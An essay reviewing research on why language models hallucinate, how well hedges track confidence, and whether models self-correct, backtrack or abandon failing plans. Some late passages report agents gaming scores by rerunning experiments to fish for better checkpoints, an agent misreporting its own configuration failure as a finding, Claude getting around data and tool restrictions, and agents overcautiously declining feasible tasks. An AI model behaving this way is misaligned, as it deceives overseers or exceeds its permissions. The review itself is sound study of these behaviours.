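Even if no rater disliked hedging, the tests developers use would favour models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a guess is worth making even with a 1% chance of being right.

The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a chance p of being right, the average score from answering is then

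p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that figure would choose the model that guesses. The comparison shows how scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from that incentive.

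Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

Pretraining leads to errors even with an error-free corpus, and Kalai and colleagues argue in the same paper that many examples of "I don't know" would not prevent most of them. The share of facts that appear only once in a corpus is a good estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if many writers in the corpus admit that they don't know someone's birthday. The model would learn the phrase, but to use it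 correctly, it would need to know which birthdays are missing from its own training data.

### Whether hedges track confidence

A model's hedges might still be useful if each one always meant the same thing. If one model wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident and another when it was 40% confident, users could learn to interpret each model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges are this consistent in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and estimated its confidence in a sentence from how many of the other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given marker.

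Within one dataset, these averages predicted a model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. The averages for different markers were close together, so a change from "perhaps" to "probably" conveyed little about the model's confidence.

Most models ranked their markers fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, whether an answer contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains.

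This could be partly because the corpus contains plenty of doubt but too little agreement about how to express it. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Each person tends to be fairly consistent, but a corpus mixes the habits of millions of people, so a model trained on it might well learn blurred meanings. Liu and Cohan did not test base models, so this explanation is only a guess.

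### How much is left for missing doubt to explain

The doubts people choose not to post probably explain very little of the error in assistants' computed probabilities. In Sanz-Guerrero's comparison, the average error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the assistants. Even if missing doubts caused all of the base models' error, they would account for only about a quarter of the assistants'. The true share is probably smaller, because limited data and imperfect training would cause some error anyway. The main exceptions would be subjects where the published record is itself biased, such as how often projects fail, but the tests do not cover these.

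The corpus has more room to influence how a model words its confidence. An assistant cast as an ideal expert would take its tone from the experts in the corpus, and base models already state their confidence badly. A shortage of hedges that match the writer's real chance of being wrong is a more plausible explanation for this than a general shortage of hedges, though nobody has measured it. The base models in Zhou's tests used more weakeners than strengtheners, which counts against a general shortage.

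If readers trust plain statements more than hedged ones, writers have a reason to remove their doubts before publishing, and raters may, for the same reason, mark down answers that express doubt. The same preference would then explain both the shortage of expressed doubt in the corpus and the raters' bias against it. Adding more expressions of doubt to the corpus would not remove the raters' bias.

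Differences between finished models also suggest that training on web text doesn't make it much harder for models to admit ignorance. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. Models made up answers for between 0.5% of the species (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (a small Llama model). The models differ in size and much else besides post-training. But developers train nearly all of them largely on web text, whose writers may have left out their doubts, and some models still learn to say that they don't know.

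## Noticing and admitting its own errors

An assistant that sounds too sure can still recover if it notices a mistake and takes it back. In early attempts to get models to do this, researchers had a model answer, check its work, and answer again. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found that this approach had not worked when the feedback came from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Models did better with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running their code, or after large-scale fine-tuning.

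A model asked to check its work may abandon right answers as well as fix wrong ones. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* describes models that wavered even on simple factual questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. If checking makes it fix half of its wrong answers but abandon a tenth of its right ones, it gains five, loses nine, and ends up with 86. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) found that prompts that made a model more critical could also make it more likely to abandon right answers.

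These failures may occur because a model can't recognize its mistake or because it recognizes the mistake and still doesn't correct it, and only the second would be a disposition.

### The same mistake from two speakers

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui tries to distinguish between these explanations. One example uses the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer "3". In one condition, Tsui puts the wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. The mistake has the same wording in both conditions. In this example, the model ended its reply after its "own" mistake, but it corrected the user's mistake and suggested using a calculator or counting blocks.

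The benchmark turns the difference into a single number:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. One version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, reached the right answer to school mathematics problems 55.6% of the time when the error was the user's and 36.3% when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.347. A score of zero means that the speaker made no difference, and a negative score means that the model did better with its own errors.

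Tsui tested 14 openly available models that do not write out long working before they answer. The table shows their average accuracy, including a condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the model's mistake:

| Test set | User's error | Model's error | Model's error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
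| 448 harder mathematics problems with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. It was about the same on logic and object-tracking puzzles (62.8%), and somewhat smaller in two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). *The Self-Correction Illusion* found a similar pattern in agents, which correct a wrong claim much more often when it comes from an outside source than when it appears in their own reasoning.

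However, the two conditions differ in more than who made the mistake. A user who sends a sum with an answer attached seems to be asking for comment, and the model has a new reply in which to give it. A reply that already contains an answer may look finished, so the model may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these influences, and claims only that the role in the conversation matters.

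The results also differ between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of its "own" errors, while Qwen3-32B recovered from about one of the 286. A shortage of corrections in web text would affect both models, so it can hardly explain the difference.

### How many real mistakes could a model catch?

Tsui inserted the benchmark's errors into the model's output, so they were not really the model's own. To check the result, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of problem. On one collection of mathematics problems, the figures rose to 10.5% to 12.5% without the hardest competition questions.

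These percentages are lower bounds on the share of mistakes the models knew enough to catch. The other mistakes are ambiguous, because a model that misses an error in a user's message may lack the knowledge or may have failed to use it. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that models could fix that share of the mistakes they leave uncorrected in everyday use. Ignorance could explain most of those mistakes, at least in small models.

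Better models may make even fewer mistakes that are easy to catch. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) gave three models 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and then corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. A DeepSeek model got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so this comparison is weak evidence.

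### Fine-tuning examples without second thoughts

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. The benchmark counts "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" as correction markers. The number in each example varies greatly between datasets:

| Fine-tuning dataset | Median example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes 2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 | 0 | 1 |
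| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

Reasoning models wrote the examples in the last two datasets. Some of the difference is due to length. OpenThoughts3 has about 10 billion tokens in 1.2 million examples, or roughly 8,000 tokens each, while the early Alpaca collection has about 200 tokens per example. But at the OpenThoughts3 rate, a 200-token answer would contain about four markers, so length can't explain the whole difference. The counts are only a rough guide to corrections, because words like "But" and "No" have many other uses.

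Tsui blames human habits for the shortage. People who write or rate example answers strongly prefer polished ones, and models that generate examples have learned this preference from them.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's average blind spot across the three test sets fell by 76.0%, from about 0.90 to 0.22. More than 98% of the training examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

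The 0.347 in the worked example is this model's blind spot on school mathematics after the extra training. Before the training, the model reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own, a blind spot of 0.971. The training made the model much better at handling its own errors but worse at handling the user's. If its accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen only to 0.44.

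Tsui also ran a control on an altered version of the same data and concluded that the error-correction content accounts for a large share of the improvement. The control was imperfect because its solutions to multiple-choice questions still involved considering and ruling out wrong options, which is also a kind of trial and correction.

Reasoning models have small or even negative blind spots. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples did slightly better with its own errors than with a user's on both mathematics sets. The Qwen3 models are more informative because the same model can work with or without a written chain of reasoning. When the error was its own, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Both modes share a pretraining corpus, so a difference in the corpus can't explain the gap.

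### What the word "Wait" shows

Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", Qwen3-14B recovered from 86.8% of its own errors even with reasoning turned off.

A model that had never learned how people correct themselves would gain little from the word "Wait". Since ordinary fine-tuning examples contain so few words that signal a correction, the models probably learned during pretraining what usually follows it. In forum posts and novels, people who say "wait, that can't be right" often go on to explain why.

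Tsui found further support for this inside two models. He measured how a model's internal state differed between its own errors and the user's. Shifting the state towards the "user" side raised the Llama model's success on school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The word "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way. Tsui suspects that models learn in pretraining to associate correction markers with second thoughts.

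Every answer in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. They also do not show how often a model would write "Wait" on its own, because a researcher supplied the word. A model can accurately predict what follows "Wait" yet almost never write it. If people usually delete their mistakes before they publish, we would expect a model to learn to write "Wait" rarely.

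The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that the corpus leaves models unable to correct themselves, but not against the idea that it makes them unlikely to start doing so. The best test of the second idea would be to put Tsui's matched errors into base models, which have no user or assistant roles by default, and count how often they flag each one. All 14 models in the benchmark had already been post-trained.

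### Corrections before post-training

Essential AI did test base models, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). The researchers gave six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge to 40 copies of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each problem came with a flawed chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The researchers then checked whether the model still reached the right answer.

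In 231 of the 240 combinations of model and problem set, the model recovered at least once from mistakes that other models had written. One small model wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave its new answer when it had been trained on 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of a full pretraining run. Models recovered at least once from their own mistakes in 154 of the 240 combinations.

The two tests used different questions, so the drop from 231 to 154 doesn't necessarily show the same blind spot. For the test on own errors, the researchers kept only especially hard questions, those that every saved copy of a given size had got wrong. One success in a whole problem set is also a very low bar, so these results show that base models can correct errors, but not that they do so reliably.

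The researchers also compared different prompts on one set of school mathematics problems. Models improved with more pretraining even when no "Wait" followed the faulty reasoning. They usually did better with "Wait," and better still with "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy with "Wait," followed a simple pattern:

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b,

where e is how often the model explicitly acknowledges an error, a is its accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake, and b is its accuracy without a prompt when it does not mention an error. With invented figures of 40% for e, 60% for a and 20% for b, the model would get 36% of the problems right. "Wait" thus seems to help mainly by getting the model to acknowledge that something is wrong. Models did this more often as pretraining went on.

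The researchers were surprised to find so much of this after training on ordinary web text, and did not identify which documents it came from. Frank forum threads are an obvious candidate. Whatever the source, the OLMo-2 results weaken the view that a base model has nothing to learn this from because people tend to delete their mistakes.

### Putting mistakes into the training data

Researchers can test what the missing corrections would have taught a model by adding some to the training data and comparing the results. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with models trained from scratch. They start from a conjecture much like the claim about withheld text, that web articles rarely contain a mistake followed immediately by its correction because an author who notices a mistake "will simply delete the error line".

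The researchers used a computer to generate school-style problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has. Each quantity depends on others, and the typical mistake is to start working out a quantity before finding the ones it depends on. In the altered training data, solutions sometimes begin such a step, go back, and start the right one. This "retry data" teaches a narrower skill than backtracking, in which a solver gives up a whole approach.

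Training on retry data raised accuracy from 78% to about 95% on problems that needed 23 operations, when the training problems had needed at most 15. Accuracy rose even though the model with retry data saw fewer problems, since both models trained on the same number of tokens. The best results came from a 50% chance of inserting a false start before each step.

The model rarely copied the many mistakes in its training data. When that data had a 20% chance of a false start, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The right step was still the most probable one at each point, so the model normally chose it and went back only after a mistake.

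Ye and colleagues also found that noticing a mistake is much easier than fixing it. They took a model trained only on correct solutions and, with a small adjustment, could tell from its internal state with 99% overall accuracy whether a step was ready to compute. When the model had just made a mistake, they could still detect it this way about 60% of the time. But using this signal to make the model redo the step raised accuracy on the same 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%.

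This is close to the ideal test of whether a corpus without corrections produces a model that doesn't correct itself, and the answer is yes. But the test compares a corpus with many corrections to one with none, and the real web contains plenty of them. It also measures correct answers rather than willingness to admit error.

A result from Ye and colleagues seems to contradict *Self-Correction Bench*. They used LoRA to fine-tune a model on retry data after training it only on correct solutions, and it did not learn to correct itself well. Retraining all of its weights worked but took about as much computation as pretraining. Tsui, however, greatly improved Llama 3.1's self-correction using LoRA and only 5,306 examples. One likely explanation is that Llama 3.1's pretraining data already included many corrections from the web, so it needed little fine-tuning to use them, while the training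 data for Ye's model had included none. If so, the two results together are good evidence that web text teaches models how to correct errors, and that fine-tuning mostly affects whether they do it.

#### Why borrowed mistakes may not help

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had much less success in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four sudoku. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the examples, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

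The planted errors were realistic. Within 10,000 tries, the program that generated them reproduced at least 95% of each model's actual multiplication errors, digit for digit. But accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On sudoku, two models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve.

The models had learned to spot planted errors but often missed natural ones. The Qwen model recognised 94% of planted sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it still recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the wrong step.

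A likely reason is that a planted error can fall anywhere, including on a step that is easy for the model, whereas a natural error falls where the model's calculation goes wrong. A student who believes 7 × 8 is 54 will probably spot a friend's slip in 6 × 3, but will check their own work with the same false belief. Wu and colleagues expected checking to be easier in sudoku, where one can look for a repeated number, but the method still mostly failed.

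It is unclear why planted errors worked for Ye and colleagues. Their models trained on retry data from the start, and the problems allowed essentially one kind of mistake. That mistake was easy to detect once the model had named the wrong quantity. By contrast, Wu's models had to find errors in their own arithmetic right after making them.

According to Wu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that training on mistakes collected beforehand can leave a model poor at correcting the ones it makes now. The paper's method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to teach models to recognise and fix their errors. This avoids the problem because the model practises on its own latest mistakes.

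This matters for the claim about withheld text because human mistakes also come from someone other than the model. If mathematicians published all their false starts, a model could learn many of the ways they go wrong and how they recover, but it might still miss the errors it is most likely to make itself.

### Fixing an error and telling someone about it

Nearly all of these tests measure whether the model ends up with the right answer. But a user also needs to know when an earlier answer was wrong. Suppose an assistant tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine in the morning and the right dose in the afternoon. If it doesn't mention the change, the person may never realise they took the wrong dose.

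Models that report an error do not always fix it, and some fixes involve errors the model never detected. Wu's models often announced a mistake and then repeated it. In Li's experiments, a Claude model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so at least about two-thirds of its corrections involved errors it had not detected. It may have solved those problems again and got a different answer, in which case it would not have known of a mistake to report.

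In the Essential AI experiments, base models became more likely to acknowledge their own errors as pretraining went on, but their success at fixing those errors rose less consistently. On general-knowledge questions, for example, the amount of pretraining correlated at 0.73 with how often a model acknowledged an error, but at only 0.09 with how often it then answered correctly. Models therefore seem to learn to write admissions of error before they can reliably use them to correct their answers.

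There is much less evidence about finished assistants. A reasoning model's small blind spot does not show that it would tell a user about an error in an earlier message, because it may correct itself only in its reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* had an automatic judge record whether a model admitted its mistake, but reports only whether the final answer was right. The unprompted apology from Claude Haiku 4.5 that Marks and colleagues described in 2026 is a single odd case, so it is weak evidence of how often assistants admit errors. Confession training directly targets this behaviour by rewarding a model for reporting its own faults.

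A better test would plant an error in an assistant's earlier message and have the user rely on it. The user might ask for help writing an email that quotes a wrong figure from that message. Researchers could count how often the assistant corrects the figure without comment, repeats it, or admits its mistake. They could also run the same conversation with the user supplying the wrong figure, as Tsui did, to see whether the assistant is more willing to point out someone else's mistake.

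The missing text might affect whether a model tells people about its errors more than whether it fixes them. People often correct themselves in public while they work on a problem, as programmers do on help forums. But someone who has given a colleague the wrong figure usually says so in person or in a private email, which web crawlers don't collect. Newspaper corrections are public, but they address readers in general and rarely help someone who has already acted on the mistake. A model's training data may therefore contain many examples of people changing their minds and far fewer of people warning someone they had misled. Nobody has counted either kind, so this is only a guess.

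## Abandoning a failing plan

A solver can spend an hour on a method that can't work and make no mistake except choosing it. Finished proofs seldom mention the methods that failed, since few people think useless work is worth reporting. A model that learned from finished proofs might keep going with a bad method because it had seen so few people drop one.

People who abandon a plan can either try another route to the same goal, which is backtracking, or give up the goal. The evidence on models differs considerably between the two.

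### A number game and two small models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied backtracking with the game Countdown, in which players combine a few numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player who starts with 30 + 4 = 34 is only two away, but can't reach 32 with the remaining 25 and 3, and has to start again. The game requires little mathematical knowledge, so success depends mainly on how well a player searches.

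The researchers used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps. The models made four attempts at each puzzle. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer and more accurate answers. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

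To find out why, the researchers used another model to count four behaviours in the models' written reasoning: backtracking, verification (checking a result), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four much more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights did little backtracking.

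Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model backtracks in 20% of its attempts and another in 0.5%. If each attempts a puzzle four times, the first has a 59% chance of backtracking at least once and the second has a 2% chance, so training rarely has any backtracking to reinforce in the second model.

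The way Qwen checked its work also changed during training. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it left out the remarks and tried combinations until it found the answer. Counting only the remarks might have wrongly suggested that Qwen had stopped checking its work.

Qwen and Llama come from different companies and differ in much besides their training text, so comparing them can't show that the text caused their results to differ. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the data the models were trained on before reinforcement learning.

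### Examples with the wrong answers

In the first test, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only the behaviours they specified. They made five sets of solutions: one with backtracking alone, three that paired backtracking with one of the other behaviours, and one with all four. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples from a set and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After this priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

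Longer answers alone did not have this effect. When the researchers primed Llama with examples whose working was empty, or filled with meaningless tokens to the same length, its score stayed at about 30% to 35%. But when they used only examples in which Claude had reached the wrong answer, Llama did just as well as with correct ones. It apparently learned the habit of dropping one approach and trying another, since it had no correct solutions to copy.

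All five sets included backtracking, so the test doesn't show whether checking alone would have been enough. When a model had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two, which suggests that the first two were more useful in Countdown. The best mix might be different for programming or essay writing.

A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught Llama to search from scratch, especially since some sets contained only wrong examples. The model probably already had much of the ability but seldom used it, as with correcting single errors.

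### Backtracking in mathematical web pages

Gandhi and colleagues also looked for these behaviours in pretraining text. They used a larger Qwen model to count them in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections built for teaching models mathematics. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in this mathematical text.

That count is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of abandoned approaches in a corpus, and it supports the view that they are scarce. It doesn't measure how much people left out, because nobody knows how often they changed their approach before publishing. Many pages may have had nothing to leave out, since a list of definitions or a table of formulas involves no approach to abandon. Developers also selected both collections from a much larger body of text, which could have removed some of the messier pages.

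The second test changed the pretraining text. The researchers sorted documents from OpenWebMath into those that showed the behaviours and those that showed almost none. They made a training set of 8.3 million tokens from each group, continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, and then applied the usual reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when its pretraining had continued on the documents that showed the behaviours, but improved little when it had continued on the others.

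This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about withheld text. The models were trained on different text, then given the same later training, and they still behaved differently afterward. The amount of text was also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a full pretraining corpus, although it came after the other pretraining text, when it may have had more influence.

The main weakness is that a Qwen model rewrote every document in both sets as a question, a passage of first-person thought and an answer. The researchers told it to make sure the thoughts contained the behaviours when it rewrote the rich set, but gave no such instruction for the poor set. Some of the backtracking may have come from Qwen and not from the people who wrote the documents. The experiment shows that more backtracking in the text can make a small model better at an arithmetic game, but not whether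 developers would get the same result by selecting more of the backtracking that people already publish.

Research on fine-tuning points the same way. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on about 17,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then estimated how much each passage had contributed to the model's success:

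influence of a passage = influence of the whole example − influence of the example without the passage,

where influence is the estimated change in the probability of correct answers if the example had counted for slightly more in training. Passages that looked for an alternative approach helped with both mathematics and code, even though the solution had already reached the right answer by then. Other researchers had dismissed such passages as overthinking, and someone tidying a solution for publication would cut them first. But these are estimates from a formula, and looking for a second method after the first has worked is easier than admitting that the first has failed.

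### Good money after bad

Starting a puzzle again takes a few lines of text, while starting again in a business can mean writing off years of spending. Management researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for cases where people keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. They have described it in projects such as the Sydney Opera House and Denver International Airport.

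Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini for the same tendency in 6,500 trials. Their first study copied a classic experiment. The model played a financial executive who gives $10 million for research to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. In the original experiment, people put the most into the first division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The model did the opposite, as its average investments in the first division show:

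| Who chose the division | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini did not put more money into its own bad choices, as a model that simply absorbed human habits from text would be expected to do. But text also contains a great deal of advice against doing so. The prompts kept the setting of a well-known experiment, with one investment in 1967 and another in 1972, so the model may have recognised the experiment and given the textbook answer.

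In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had already chosen a division. After poor results, it never supported a plan to invest in the same division again, in 500 trials. The other results make it doubtful that this was good judgement. The model supported a switch to the other division in only 12.6% of trials after poor results, but in 85.8% after good ones. An adviser who followed the evidence would support switching more often after poor results, so it's hard to say what the model was responding to.

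The third study had two copies of the model discuss the decision after a bad result. They reinvested in the failing division in 46.2% of trials when one of them was in charge, and in 99.2% when they were equals. The published numbers are inconsistent, so the second figure, though alarming, isn't reliable. Barkett and colleagues report that one division received 46.2% of the money in the first group and 99.2% in the second, but only 48.7% overall. Because the groups were almost the same size, the overall figure should be about 73%. At one point in their discussion, they also list this study among those in which the model behaved rationally.

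In the fourth study, the researchers had the model play a finance chief with strong reasons to keep funding a declining division. He had championed it for more than twenty years, his stock options depended on it, and he was worried about his job, his divorce and his child's tuition fees. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the division 69% on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

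The researchers had no version of this story without the pressures, so they compared the result with an even split. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to prop up the division, distinct from an inability to accept past spending as lost. And the model may only have predicted what such a man would do. Novels and business histories contain many people who can't give up on a project, and a model trained on them should be able to portray one. The fourth study is therefore better evidence of the characters a model can write than of how an assistant behaves without an assigned role.

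### Agents with an impossible task

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. If a tool it needs is missing, it should detect this and stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this with 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. They ran solvable tasks with three strong models, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. They checked a sample of the resulting tasks by hand and found that about 94% were impossible. They then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

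GPT-5.5 did best but still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, compared with 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. However, Qwen3.5-9B completed more of the original, solvable tasks (57.9%, versus 51.1% for GPT-5.5). One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 also declined some tasks it could have done.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for that kind of excessive caution with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one and refuse or ask a question about the other. In one example, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version, but the official registry lists 2025. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks in a pair right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25%.

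The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. A model's ability to hold back was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks. Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, they cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and told the user the rebooking had failed.

Both tests mostly measure whether an agent sees a reason not to begin. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the agent has to decide before it has done any work. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent can discover the problem during the task in only 97 of the 263 pairs. An agent that has spent hours on a plan is in a different position, because it predicts its next step from text that includes its own earlier work.

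### Stuck in research

This is easier to see in longer projects. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) studied agents that work on open-ended research and engineering problems, sometimes for days. The agents propose a solution, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Separate runs of the same agent on the same problem often got stuck at quite different scores, and giving them much more computing time didn't close the gap. Each run kept producing similar solutions.

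The remedy was to copy the agent at intervals, let each copy keep the files but start a new conversation, and continue from the highest-scoring copy. Across 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs, with the same computing budget.

If the old conversation was hindering the agents, they may have been treating their own earlier choices as evidence, like the simulated agents in *Shaking the foundations*. Nobody had trained those simulated agents on a corpus with missing failures. But the method also repeatedly selects the best copy, so the fresh conversation can't explain all of the improvement.

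*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes agents getting stuck on a single, harder problem. They had to invent a new way of training models, with 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. After allowing for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. When they stopped making progress, both agents reran nearly identical experiments so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

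The agents seem to have known that the reruns would not improve the method, so this was probably not stubbornness. They had stopped trying to solve the problem and were trying to raise the number. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the opposite mistake and gave up on a good plan too early. Its training data probably included the paper, and it began to implement the method that was known to work, but dropped it after several disappointing experiments.

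Agents can also fail to notice that a plan has gone wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their group's ordinary work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. A person would probably have raised the limit and started again, but the model reported the failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on the group's work met the standard it expects of its employees.

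Other agents notice what is blocking them and look for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions on data or on its own tools when it should have stopped. The company says the cases it found had minimal effects outside its tests. It published them as examples, so they don't show how often this happens. When one approach was blocked, these agents readily switched to another, but they did not give up the task.

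### What a reward for finishing would do

That pattern is what one would expect from training that pays only for finished work. Suppose a finished task earns one point, and an agent has a chance p of finishing if it carries on. If an honest report of failure earns s points and extra effort costs nothing, carrying on pays on average whenever

p > s.

When an honest report of failure earns nothing (s = 0), the agent should carry on as long as it has any chance of success. If the report earned 0.3 points, an agent with a 10% chance should stop. The same reward also favours switching to a better method, because that raises the chance of success (p). Reinforcement learning that rewards completion should therefore produce agents that readily change methods but are reluctant to give up on a goal.

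If models instead persist because they have read about too few abandoned plans, they should also be slow to change methods. Llama was slow to change methods before priming, and Qwen much less so. In Countdown, rewarding correct answers made a model backtrack more, provided it already backtracked sometimes. But an agent that admitted defeat could never have had a higher expected score than one that guessed.

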